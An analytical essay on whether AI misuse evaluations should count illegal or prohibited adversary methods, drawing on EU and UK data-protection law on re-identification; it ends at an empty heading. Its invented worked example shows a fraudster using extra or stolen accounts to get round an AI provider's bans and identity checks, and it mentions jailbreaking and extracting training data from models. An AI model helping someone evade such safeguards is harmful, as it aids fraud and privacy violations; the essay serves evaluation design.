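# Should safety evaluations discount adversary methods that are illegal or prohibited?

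## What does an evaluation assume about its adversary?

AI developers and government institutes run safety evaluations to find out whether an AI system could contribute to serious harm. For deliberate misuse, such as fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, evaluators have to decide how skilled, rich and patient they assume the adversary is. They also have to decide whether the adversary breaks rules. A criminal can buy stolen passwords or bribe an employee, and anyone can ignore a website's terms of use. Evaluators who exclude such methods can reach a different conclusion about the same system than those who include them.

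Misuse evaluations come in two kinds. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do or help someone do, usually with its protections switched off. Evaluators might ask it virology questions, give it a hacking exercise, or run a trial in which one group of volunteers works with the model and another has only a search engine. Such a trial measures *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. A *safeguard evaluation* tests how well the developer's protections stop misuse, using a red team of testers who play the attacker and try to get past them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sorts these protections into three types. System safeguards stop a user who already has access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep would-be misusers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working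 as new attacks appear.

The two results fit together. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the case of an imaginary developer whose assistant refuses harmful requests, checks identities and bans repeat offenders. Capability evaluations help the developer to estimate $p(t)$, the chance that an attempt at harm succeeds after someone has put in an amount of time $t$. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$, the damage from a success, $D$, and the distribution of how long people are willing to persist, $f_T(t)$. Expected yearly harm is then

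$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

and the assistant's own contribution is $R$ with the protected assistant on the market minus $R$ with no assistant at all. The safeguard evaluation supplies a delay. If a misuser needs $r$ answers, would get $Q$ of them a day from an unprotected model, and loses $E(r)$ days to refusals and bans, then work that took $r/Q$ days now takes $r/Q + E(r)$, and some people give up first.

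Most of those terms describe the people attempting misuse, including how many try, how long they keep at it and how fast they recover from a ban. A developer cannot estimate these terms without first deciding who those people are.

In computer security, Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" is meaningless without asking "Secure from whom?" Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes the same case for AI and criticizes developers for routinely leaving the answer implicit. Results are hard to interpret when the actor is unstated, and two laboratories with different unstated actors cannot compare results because each measures uplift from a different baseline. For example, a model might add almost nothing to what a trained microbiologist can do but a great deal to what a novice can. On safeguards, *Towards Safe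 World Models* (2026) argues that a study testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

### The adversary specification

An *adversary specification* is a written description of the adversary an evaluation assumes. It can be very short. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, assumes someone with general scientific literacy and no expertise in the field, who can query a commercial model repeatedly and has no wet laboratory. This description leaves open how long they will persist and whether they would use somebody else's account.

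A full specification of the adversary has seven parts. The *goal* is the harm the adversary wants to cause. The US standards agency NIST, in the draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), ties the goal to a particular actor, a way of using the model and a mechanism by which harm follows, and calls the combination a threat profile. *Skill* here means skill with AI systems. Zhang's scale starts with a person who types prompts into an existing chat window and, near the top, includes someone who can alter the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Knowledge* covers both the subject (chemistry, network intrusion) and the system under attack, and an attacker is called white-box if they know the system's internals and black-box if they see only its answers.

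*Money* and *time* are the easiest assumptions to specify. Zhang's money bands run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time bands from less than a day to more than six months. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with less than $30,000, and count an effort as an attempt only if the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. *Access* ranges from a limited interface on the provider's servers to possession of the model's weights.

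The last part is *willingness to break rules*, which specifications often omit. None of the six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy covers it. One of the taxonomy's worked examples is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million to spend. Five security consultants could receive the same six ratings, so only the label identifies the group as criminal. Descriptions of access can also leave out whether the adversary breaks rules, since someone with "access to the commercial interface" might hold one account in his own name or fifty in other people's.

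*Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) is an older precedent for writing down which laws an adversary is assumed to break. It describes 22 standard attackers that the chipmaker Intel drew up for its own risk managers. One of the eight attributes that define them, "Limits", records how far each attacker is prepared to break the law. Attackers at the lowest of its four levels keep to the law and to a professional code, as an auditor does. Those at the second level keep only to the law, those at the third commit minor, non-violent offences such as trespass, and those at the fourth disregard the law entirely. Most of Intel's attackers are on the upper two levels.

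### Ends, methods and terms

The term "illegal misuse" covers several things that an evaluator needs to distinguish. One is an unlawful goal, such as fraud, which is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses. An evaluation of fraud risk that excluded unlawful goals would have nothing to test.

An *unlawful method* breaks criminal, civil or regulatory law, as bribery and the use of stolen credentials do. The user's purpose may still be harmless, as when a student logs in to a stranger's account to get help with an essay. A fraudster who types a question into his own account has an unlawful purpose but uses an ordinary method. A *prohibited method* breaks only a contract, a licence or a provider's terms of use. A standard example is opening a second account where the terms allow only one. The provider may close both accounts, but the user will not be prosecuted.

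Terms of use create a further problem because they forbid goals as well as methods. A provider that limits each person to one account will probably also ban fraud, so an evaluator who excluded everything the terms forbid would exclude fraud itself as well as the use of a second account to commit it. The AI Security Institute instead suggests that developers turn a rule in their usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent that use. Testers can then use the prohibition to decide what to attack.

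NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, where someone breaks into a system they have no right to enter, from unauthorised use, where someone misuses access that the provider legitimately gave. Its examples of unauthorised use are breaking the terms of service and jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get round a model's refusals. This distinction is similar to the one between unlawful and prohibited methods but not identical, since an employee who takes a bribe to run queries for an outsider has legitimate access but is committing a crime.

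What the tester may do is a separate question from what the adversary would do, but people easily confuse the two. A red team is not allowed to buy stolen accounts, so it leaves them out of the test, and the report then treats them as no threat. Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake. Their developer has a red team look for ways around the identity checks and uses expert judgement for strategies "that are illegal to pursue", so the evaluation covers a criminal adversary without the testers committing crimes. Permission can also change what a tester may do without changing what the adversary may do. NIST suggests that developers waive their terms of service and legal liability for red teams, which lets testers attempt jailbreaks that remain forbidden to everyone else. A developer can also give testers a working account in place of a stolen one. Such an account is a *granted step*, meaning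 something a tester receives because a real adversary would get it unlawfully.

### Exclude, weigh or include

An evaluator can treat an unlawful or prohibited method in three ways. To *exclude* it is to leave it out of the specification, as if the adversary would never use it. To *include* it is to count it in full, at whatever money and time it requires. This assumes a *rule-breaking adversary*, one who uses such methods whenever they are worthwhile. To *weigh* it is to count it at a discount, either by treating the risk of punishment as an added expense or by estimating how likely the adversary is to try it.

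Schneier's attack trees show how excluding illegal methods can change an evaluation's result. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on branches. If any one of several branches would work, the attacker takes the cheapest; if a branch needs several steps, their costs add up. An analyst can label each step with its price and whether it is legal. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the analyst excludes bribery because it is illegal, the safe looks more secure even though it hasn't changed. Schneier's account makes this choice depend on the attacker, since members of organised crime will risk jail, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

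Another example is a hosted AI assistant, which runs on its provider's servers, so every user needs an account. The assistant refuses to help with fraud when it recognises the request, and the provider bans anyone who keeps asking. An identity check makes new accounts slow to open. A would-be fraudster wants several hundred messages, each tailored to a different company and impersonating one of its suppliers. Each account yields a few usable messages before the provider bans it, and he needs about twenty accounts to get them all. The help is worth $1,000 to him. These figures are invented.

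He has three routes. He can ask openly from his own account and get a twentieth of what he needs. He can break the terms of service by opening twenty extra accounts, using spare phone numbers and details his friends agreed to lend him. At $75 each in fees and time, these cost him $1,500. We assume this route breaks no law where he lives, though using a forged passport would. He can also buy twenty stolen accounts at $10 each, for $200. Suppose the system passes if the cheapest route that works costs more than the help is worth.

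| Treatment | Cheapest route that works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude stolen and extra accounts | None | Pass |
| Exclude stolen accounts, include extra accounts | Extra accounts, $1,500 | Pass |
| Weigh stolen accounts at an added $2,000, include extra accounts | Extra accounts, $1,500 | Pass |
| Weigh stolen accounts at an added $400, include extra accounts | Stolen accounts, $600 | Fail |
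| Include both | Stolen accounts, $200 | Fail |

The assistant is the same in every row, but the verdict changes, and so does the safeguard that its safety seems to depend on. If the evaluation excludes both methods, the bans look sufficient. If it counts extra accounts, the identity check keeps the price up. Stolen accounts get around that check because their real owners have already passed it. A provider that includes them learns that it should spend money on login security, which it would otherwise have no reason to examine.

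The two weighing rows show how much the verdict depends on the size of the discount. For a person planning no other crime, $2,000 might be a fair price for the risk of being caught with stolen accounts. But this person already intends fraud, so only the *marginal sanction*, the extra expected punishment that one more offence adds, should deter him, and that could be small. Estimating it defensibly is a separate problem. The verdict also depends on other parts of the specification. If the help were worth $2,000 to him, the system would fail because of the extra accounts alone, however the evaluation treated stolen ones.

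Excluding illegal methods can sometimes make a system look more dangerous than it is. Capability evaluations measure how much a system adds to what an adversary could do without it, known as uplift, and NIST tells developers to account for the tools that threat actors already have. Suppose criminals sell ready-made scam scripts nearly as good as the assistant's. An evaluator who ignores these scripts because buying them is illegal will underestimate what a fraudster could do without the assistant, and so overstate what the assistant adds. Whether evaluators count illegal methods or exclude them, they have to do the same when estimating what the adversary can do with the assistant and without it.

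### Why compare data-protection law?

Data protection has had to describe a hypothetical attacker for longer than most fields. European data-protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so anyone who wants to publish, for example, hospital records with the names removed has to specify an adversary by asking who could carry out a *re-identification*, that is, work out whom a record is about, and by what methods. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July to update an opinion from 2014. The EU standard depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used", and courts have had to decide whether that includes illegal means. The UK regulator calls its hypothetical attacker the "motivated intruder".

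The same test now applies to AI models. A trained model can retain personal data from its training material, and someone who knows how to prompt it can retrieve that data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board advised that such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting a person's data out of it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should judge this by the means reasonably likely to be used, taking into account factors that red teams also consider, such as cost, time, available technology, and the additional information a given person might have. They should also consider "unintended third parties accessing the AI model". A developer who trains a model on personal data can therefore face questions about rule-breaking adversaries from both a privacy regulator and its own misuse team.

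## When does EU data-protection law leave unlawful means out of account?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers information about an "identified or identifiable" person but not anonymous information. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, explains how to decide whether someone is identifiable. An assessor must consider all the means that the data's controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The assessor judges what is reasonably likely from "all objective factors", such as the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available and how that technology is developing.

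These examples do not include lawfulness, and neither did the equivalent recital of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The text alone would allow an assessor to count a burglary if it was cheap and likely enough. The idea that illegal means might be excluded comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

### Breyer and the lawful route

The leading case is the CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions, most of which logged every visit. The logs recorded the page, any search terms, the time, and the visitor's IP address, the number assigned to a device's internet connection. The institutions kept them to fend off attacks and help prosecute the attackers. Breyer asked the German courts to stop the institutions from storing his address after a visit ended. His internet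 provider assigned him a new address for each connection (a "dynamic" address), so the institutions could not tell from their logs who he was. The provider could identify him because its records linked addresses to subscribers.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether such an address is personal data for a website operator when only a third party can identify the person behind it. The CJEU held that one person need not hold all the identifying information. The test was whether combining the log with the provider's records was a means likely to be used. In paragraph 46, the court followed its Advocate General (an adviser who gives the judges an independent opinion) and held that the test would not be met if identification was "prohibited by law or practically impossible". Disproportionate effort in time, cost and manpower could make it practically impossible. The sentence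 ends "so that the risk of identification appears in reality to be insignificant".

German law did not allow the internet provider to give names directly to a website operator. But after a cyberattack, the operator could contact the competent authority, which could obtain the name from the provider and start criminal proceedings. The CJEU concluded, subject to checks by the German court, that the operator had legal means of identifying its visitors and that their IP addresses were therefore personal data.

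So the outcome depended on a lawful route, the one through the authorities. Because that route was enough, the judges did not discuss whether an employee of the internet provider might sell a subscriber's name or whether someone might steal the records. The remark about prohibited identification therefore did not affect the outcome in Breyer's own case, but the CJEU repeated it in 2024 in *OC v Commission*, a dispute over a press release, and again in 2025.

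### What EDPS v SRB added

The 2025 case, the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It then sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte to assess. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code in place of a name, and only the SRB could match codes to people. Several participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte.

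The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that coded data always remains personal data as long as somebody holds the key. The CJEU disagreed. As Chiara (2025) explains in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, the same data can be personal for the organisation with the key and anonymous for a recipient without it. For the data to be anonymous for the recipient, the recipient must be unable to undo the coding or to identify people in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. If it cannot be ruled out that the recipient has reasonable means of doing this, the data is personal for the recipient too. The SRB still lost on the privacy statement. The CJEU judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position when the SRB collected the comments, so the court did not have to decide whether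 the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

This judgment matters for unlawful means because it ties the assessment to particular people. A legal prohibition may be a good reason to expect that Deloitte will not identify anyone, but a poor reason to expect the same of a data thief. The judges did not draw that distinction. In paragraph 82, which Chiara quotes, they called the risk insignificant "in that" the law forbids identifying the person or nobody could do it in practice. *Breyer* had used "so that" instead. The older wording can mean that a prohibition matters when it makes the risk insignificant, whereas the newer wording is easier to read as meaning that the risk is insignificant by definition if the law prohibits identification.

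### The circularity problem

Taken literally, the second reading leads to an absurd result:

1. Data is personal only if someone has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people in it.
2. Means that the law prohibits are not reasonably likely to be used.
3. The law prohibits identifying the people in this data.
4. So nobody has such means, and the data is anonymous.

Suppose a hospital publishes patient records without names but with full dates of birth and postcodes, and anyone could match them to a public register in an afternoon. The legislature then makes the matching a crime, as the UK did when it criminalised re-identification without the controller's consent. By the argument above, the new crime would turn the records into anonymous data, so the hospital would have no duty under the GDPR to secure them, to tell patients about a leak, or to limit who receives them. A law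 meant to protect patients would remove most of their protection and leave them dependent on the police catching offenders.

The third premise may hold even without a special offence. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, and a stranger who matches hospital records out of curiosity is unlikely to have one. This makes the argument circular. If the records are personal data, the GDPR prohibits the matching, so the means are left out of account and the records are anonymous. But the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous records, so nothing prohibits the matching, the means count again, and the records are personal data.

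The second half of that loop has an answer, because a stranger who identifies a patient then holds personal data, and the GDPR applies from then on, whatever the status of the original records. This removes the contradiction, but the bad result remains, because the records still count as anonymous until someone breaks the law with them.

The argument does not make quite everything anonymous, because the third premise usually has exceptions. In *Breyer*, for example, there was a lawful route to identification through the authorities, so the IP addresses stayed personal data. But this is a strange basis for protection. The GDPR's predecessor protected visitors to German government websites because the police could lawfully learn their names, and the danger of a leak played no part.

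The phrase "in reality" solves the problem if it makes the test a factual one, in which a prohibition counts only to the extent that it changes what people do. Premise 2 is then false as a general rule, because some prohibited means are unlikely to be used but others are used every day. Making it a crime to match hospital records would make the records anonymous only if such matching then became vanishingly rare. On this reading, illegality is one more influence on how likely a means is to be used, alongside cost and time, and the law has no special category for illegal means.

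That reading is more sensible, and the words "appears in reality" are hard to explain without it, but the CJEU has not explicitly adopted it. The court did not explain in *Breyer* or *EDPS v SRB* how to tell whether people obey a particular prohibition, or how small a risk must be to count as insignificant. Some circularity also remains when the GDPR itself is the prohibition that keeps the risk low, because a finding that the data are anonymous would take them outside the GDPR and so remove the prohibition that justified the finding. An assessor can avoid this by estimating what people would do if the GDPR did not cover the data.

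### Expected recipients and unexpected attackers

The CJEU could leave these questions open partly because its cases involved people who were expected to use the data. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, reviews the case law and finds that the judges consider anticipated uses of the data by anticipated people. The cases involved the following parties: a government website operator and an internet provider in *Breyer*; a vehicle manufacturer and the independent repairers who wanted its vehicle identification numbers in *Scania* (2023); and an advertising trade body and its members in *IAB Europe* (2024). Stalla-Bourdillon calls the unintended attacker the "missing piece" in this case law.

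Stalla-Bourdillon wants the test to include a "situationally relevant attacker", meaning an adversary whose capabilities, motivation and resources fit the data and where it is kept. The CJEU would then have to decide whether the people who are supposed to have the data could reasonably be expected to combine it with identifying information, and whether everyone holding the data, including its recipients, has taken appropriate measures against relevant attacks.

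*EDPS v SRB*, decided a few months later, did not change this assessment. In *Between Nuance and Caution* (2025), Stalla-Bourdillon observes that the judgment still seems to concern access by the anticipated recipient only. The CJEU did not consider that a recipient like Deloitte may have to keep unauthorised people out before the data can be called anonymous. The article recommends that regulators fill this gap with the UK's motivated intruder test, because it makes assessors start by modelling the threat.

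The criticism also helps explain why the rule on prohibited means looked harmless. A prohibition probably does stop an audit firm or a federal ministry, which has lawyers and a lot to lose, including its reputation. A court that considers only such recipients can treat "prohibited" as nearly the same as "unlikely". That reasoning fails for a thief, who has already ignored one prohibition to get the data.

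*OC v Commission* goes a little further than the other cases. The press release was meant for journalists, so the CJEU took account of investigative reporters, who are better at research than the average reader. The court also noted that the law sets no conditions on who might identify someone. Nothing in the case law therefore stops an assessor from considering criminals, but the CJEU has never required it.

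National regulators have sometimes been less trusting. Stalla-Bourdillon describes a 2023 decision against Doctissimo, a French health website that claimed to have anonymised its users' quiz results. Its contractor had replaced IP addresses with hashes, scrambled values computed from the originals, but had not used a secret key. IP addresses are finite in number, so Doctissimo could have hashed every possible one and looked for matches. The French regulator considered what the company and third parties could do with the data, and rejected the claim of anonymisation.

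### The presumption that people obey the law

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the most detailed official answer to the problem in its draft anonymisation guidelines. It accepts the case law and points out that the rule of law "properly limited" the people in the CJEU's cases, and that a prohibition really did stop them. From this it derives a general assumption that people will follow the law, which evidence can rebut. That amounts to the factual reading of "in reality", with a default assumption of compliance added.

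To rebut the assumption there must be "sufficient evidence of a concrete risk" that someone is reasonably likely to use the unlawful means anyway. The EDPB lists four kinds of evidence, and leaves room for others:

- Authorities do not effectively monitor or enforce the prohibition, or the penalty is too weak to deter.
- The gains from breaking it might outweigh the cost, the effort and the potential risks.
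- The data is especially vulnerable to illegal access because it lacks protection. This applies both to the supposedly anonymous data and to any other data that would help to identify people.
- People have breached or got round the prohibition before in comparable situations.

The assumption that people will obey the law can hold for one party and fail for another. In one worked example, a media company wants to share data with a local public authority. The data is anonymous unless someone combines it with privileged information on the company's servers. Those servers have outdated security, but breaking into them is illegal. The company concludes that the authority will obey the law, so the data is anonymous for the authority. It then considers outsiders who might intercept the data in transit. Some of them are beyond the reach of EU law, and there have already been several break-ins at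 this company and others like it. These outsiders could probably also hack the servers and combine the two sets of data. The data is therefore not anonymous for them, so the company decides to upgrade its security and test again.

In this example, the illegality of hacking is a good reason to ignore it when assessing the authority but not when assessing the outsiders, even though the method and the prohibition are the same. Including the unlawful method shows the company which safeguard needs work, as it does with the stolen accounts that an AI provider can detect only by counting them.

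The EDPB's list of people who may be relevant is much wider than the CJEU's cases. It includes rogue employees, unethical companies that exploit legal grey areas, foreign intelligence agencies that domestic law may not restrain, and cybercriminals, who "may simply break the law". Which of them an assessor must consider depends on who might directly or indirectly receive the data. The Board also warns against dismissing people because they seem to lack a motive, since motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and someone may identify a person by accident or under compulsion. It prefers to weigh the cost, effort and risk of getting the information against what it would be worth to the person who would get it.

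In the terms used for AI evaluations, this is mostly a choice between excluding a method and including it. A controller excludes an unlawful method by default. If there is good enough evidence of a concrete risk, the controller includes the method and assesses it like any other. The controller weighs gains and penalties when deciding whether to include the method, but the guidelines give no numbers or formula for this.

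The starting point also has a statistical weakness. It is true that most people obey the law most of the time, but anonymity can fail because of a single person who does not. If each of $n$ people with access to the data would ignore the prohibition with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose one person in a thousand would use unlawful means. The chance that at least one person does so is about 2% for a team of twenty at a consultancy, and more than 99.9% for 10,000 people who download a public file. The general presumption that people won't use such means is equally true of both groups, but it doesn't help in assessing the second. An assessor who applies it to each person separately could approve a public release even though someone is almost certain to use unlawful means.

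The evidence requirement may be difficult to meet for new datasets or new kinds of system, because they have no history of comparable breaches and weak enforcement often shows only after offences have gone unpunished. The presumption is also in some tension with *EDPS v SRB*. Stalla-Bourdillon reads that judgment as requiring whoever claims anonymity to establish that re-identification can reasonably be ruled out, whereas the presumption lets the same claimant rely on a statute until contrary evidence turns up. The two are consistent only if claimants have to look for that evidence, which the draft implies with its examples but does not clearly require.

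The EDPB's advice is also not entirely consistent about hackers. In one passage it says that, where data has appropriate security controls, access is a means reasonably likely to be used only by authorised users. Yet in a later example, a research institute with state-of-the-art security still considers people who might hack in and steal its table of medical data, "out of caution", because a leak is possible over a long period. To link a record to a person, the thief would already have to know that the person was in the table, along with their sex, year of birth and approximate postcode. The institute concludes that the friends and relatives who might know this are extremely unlikely to come across the leaked table. The example is the better guide because it assumes the break-in has succeeded and then tests whether anyone could be identified, so the result does not depend on a guess about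 how many hackers the law deters.

A cautious controller can avoid the presumption by using the Board's "simplified approach", in which the controller ignores differences in what various people can obtain and asks whether anybody could re-identify the data. This can go beyond what the law requires and lead the controller to treat anonymous data as personal. The Board presents this as a deliberate trade-off, in which the controller accepts more false alarms to miss fewer risks.

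Controllers may have to rely more on the presumption in future, because other obstacles to re-identification are shrinking. The EDPB notes that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware in reasonable time, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further, including for gathering information from scattered public sources. Controllers used to be able to cite cost and time as independent reasons to call a method unlikely, but where those reasons no longer hold, they may be able to cite only the law.

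### Why a contract counts for less

The EDPB does not accept a contractual ban as a "prohibition by law", even if it binds the parties, because they can revise the contract or disregard it entirely. Contract terms can affect which means people are likely to use, but a controller should use them only to complement technical measures, and should consider how strong their effect really is. The terms should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable.

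By default, then, the assessment excludes an unlawful method unless there is evidence for including it, but includes a method that only a contract prohibits. This is defensible as a rough guide to deterrence, since most people fear prison more than a lawsuit, but it can get individual cases backwards. A company that would lose its main supplier by breaching a contract may take the contract more seriously than an offence that nobody has ever prosecuted. A careful assessor would find this by applying the four kinds of evidence to the offence and examining the contract's actual strength, but would have to depart from the default for both.

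The Board has itself given contracts some weight. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company Alphabet must share search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission drew up measures for anonymising it. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the Board accepted contract-backed anonymisation of click data that it called highly unique. In the letter, the Board's chair, Talus (2026), describes the Board's comments as "highly contextual" and warns that the same measures might not be sufficient where legal or practical circumstances differ. The Commission enforces this regime and would monitor the measures, which makes breaking the terms riskier than breaking an ordinary private agreement. That may justify treating the case differently, though it also shows how much the answer depends on who monitors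 compliance.

### The draft and the Digital Omnibus

These guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB took comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. One is unlikely to come soon, since the EDPB's report on another consultation (2026), about online platforms, came out almost eleven months after that consultation closed. The presumption of obedience could change in the final version, and in any case guidelines do not bind the CJEU.

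Legislation could still change the GDPR's definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a new definition, under which data would not necessarily be personal just because it could be used to identify someone. National governments opposed the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Council, which represents them, agreed in October to keep the existing definition and add standards on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, which it must do before the three institutions can begin final negotiations. The GDPR's definition therefore remains unchanged, as does the uncertainty about unlawful means.

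### Applying the test to AI models

The EDPB had already applied the same standard to trained AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the Board does not consider a model anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data about the people in its training material. Whether any other model is anonymous depends on the case, because the model may have memorised personal data during training.

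A developer that claims its model is anonymous can support the claim by showing that nobody can single out an individual, link records about them, or infer information about them. If it can't show all three, it can thoroughly evaluate the identification risks instead. Either way, it has to document its protective measures and show that they work, which may include measuring the risk. The EDPB's 2026 draft adds a description of one likely attack, in which someone prompts a model with information they already have about a particular person to extract new information about them.

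The Opinion's instruction to consider unintended third parties covers attackers, who are absent from the CJEU's cases. Stalla-Bourdillon considers the instruction particularly important for that reason. A developer therefore cannot limit its assessment to paying customers who follow the terms of use.

The Opinion also distinguishes publicly available models from restricted ones, and expects regulators to consider "different levels of testing and resistance to attacks" for each. Publicly available models are easier to attack. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody can download them, run as many queries as they like on their own machines and examine the parameters directly, with no provider to notice a suspicious pattern or close an account. With thousands of downloads, the calculation about a single lawbreaker applies in full. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers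 can limit queries and watch for attempts to extract data.

Even when access is restricted, some unlawful means still matter, though the restriction changes which ones. If a hosted model's terms forbid prompting for personal data, those terms are only a contract under the 2026 draft, so the developer should test what users could extract by ignoring them. Logging in with somebody else's password or stealing the weights would usually be a crime, so the developer could start by presuming that people obey the law. It would have to drop that presumption if, for example, criminals had already taken over accounts on similar services, or if the weights were valuable and poorly protected.

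In what Stalla-Bourdillon considers probably the most contentious part of the Opinion, the Board seems to accept that if a developer processes personal data unlawfully but then successfully anonymises it, the GDPR does not apply to the anonymised result. A developer that had trained a model on data it had no right to use would therefore have a strong interest in a finding of anonymity, and could easily make that finding more likely by assuming that nobody would use unlawful means to identify people.

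## How has the UK's motivated intruder test treated crime?

The test that Stalla-Bourdillon recommends to EU regulators comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection and freedom-of-information law in the UK. An organisation that wants to call its data anonymous imagines a *motivated intruder*, someone who wants to identify a person in the data, and assesses whether the intruder would succeed. UK and EU law apply the same standard, which considers the means reasonably likely to be used. But because the ICO describes a specific adversary, it has had to decide whether that adversary commits crimes. In 2012 it assumed that the intruder would not, but in 2025 it decided that this depends on how much the data is worth to the intruder.

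### Two descriptions of the intruder

The earlier description is in the ICO's *Anonymisation* (2012), a code of practice. The then-Commissioner believed it was the first on the subject from any European data-protection authority. The later description is in the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* (2025), a chapter of the guidance that replaced the code.

| | 2012 code | 2025 guidance |
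|---|---|---|
| General ability | Reasonably competent; uses the internet, libraries and public documents; questions people who may know more | The same |
| Prior knowledge | None to begin with | Depends on the intruder's relationship to the person |
| Specialist skill or equipment | Not assumed | Possible, depending on the data's value to the intruder |
| Crime | Not assumed | Possible, depending on the data's value to the intruder |
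| Doctors and others with a duty of confidentiality | Unlikely to be intruders | Unlikely, but assessors should consider what might make them break the rules |
| AI chatbots | Not listed | Listed as an obvious source, alongside libraries and church records |

The 2012 code ruled out hacking skills, special equipment and "criminality such as burglary" only as ways to reach data that is kept securely. The intruder could still have an unlawful goal. The code lists financial gain and "nefarious personal reasons" among the possible motives. It also says that an organisation which re-identifies people without their knowledge or consent will generally be obtaining personal data unlawfully, and could face a penalty of up to £500,000.

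The ICO dealt with skill and crime in the same sentence of its code, but justified only the limit on skill. It explained that the intruder should be more capable than a "relatively inexpert" member of the public, but less capable than someone with a great deal of specialist expertise, analytical power or prior knowledge. This is a reason to leave out hackers, but not burglars, who may not need much expertise, or someone who pays a clerk to copy a file, who needs none.

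The 2025 guidance still treats the two together, but now both depend on "the perceived value of the data" to the intruder. For financial data, confidential files and other valuable material, assessors should consider intruders with stronger capabilities, tools and resources. The condition is sensible because people take larger risks for larger gains, but assessors could easily misapply it by considering only the data's market price. The ICO's examples of intruders include stalkers and estranged partners, and one address in an otherwise dull dataset could be worth a great deal to either.

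Whether a crime is worthwhile also depends on its cost and risk, so an intruder might commit an inexpensive, low-risk crime even when the data is worth little. If criminals sell a leaked customer list for a few pounds, an intruder might buy it to identify people in a dataset that nobody would commit burglary for. Elsewhere in the guidance, the ICO tells assessors to take a method more seriously as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. It does not connect that advice to crime or suggest how valuable data must be before an assessor should expect criminals.

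Legal prohibitions still matter under the new guidance, but mainly for people who are supposed to have the data. When an organisation discloses data to known recipients, it should consider whether identification is "technically and legally possible". The ICO contrasts this with unauthorised access, such as hacking or access by rogue employees. A ban on re-identification therefore supports a claim of anonymity when a research institute receives the data, but offers little reassurance about someone who breaks in. The EDPB draws a similar distinction by presuming that people obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary. The ICO's version is simpler to apply, because an assessor who is already considering a break-in doesn't have to prove that the intruder might break another law.

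The change for professionals is smaller. A doctor might recognise a patient in an anonymised case study, but in 2012 the ICO thought it reasonable to assume that doctors would not be motivated intruders if their profession clearly required confidentiality and ethical conduct. It still starts from that assumption, but now tells assessors to look for circumstances in which such people might break their rules, "eg for financial gain". A doctor who does so may break professional rules, a contract or the civil law without committing a crime. The ICO has therefore relaxed its assumption that people will avoid unlawful or prohibited methods.

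### Missing reasons

The ICO did not explain the change on crime in the guidance or in its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), where it nominated the guidance for an international prize and described the intruder test in terms of cost, time and technology. The new wording followed a long revision. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the ICO published drafts in 2021 and 2022, and DWF's *Anonymisation pseudonymisation and privacy enhancing technologies* (2021) summarises an October 2021 draft in which the intruder still had no prior knowledge. When a member of the public later asked for its guidance on the test, the ICO (2024) replied that its only internal documents about it were three reviews of tribunal decisions.

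One plausible reason for the change is that the 2025 guidance tells organisations to consider unauthorised access. Hacking is normally a crime, so an assessor can't consider hackers while assuming that the intruder never commits an offence. Another possible reason is that the GDPR replaced the 1995 directive after 2012, though the wording of the test barely changed. Neither explanation comes from the ICO, and without its reasons it is hard to tell how far it meant the change to go. The guidance may change again, because the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

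### What the tribunals approved

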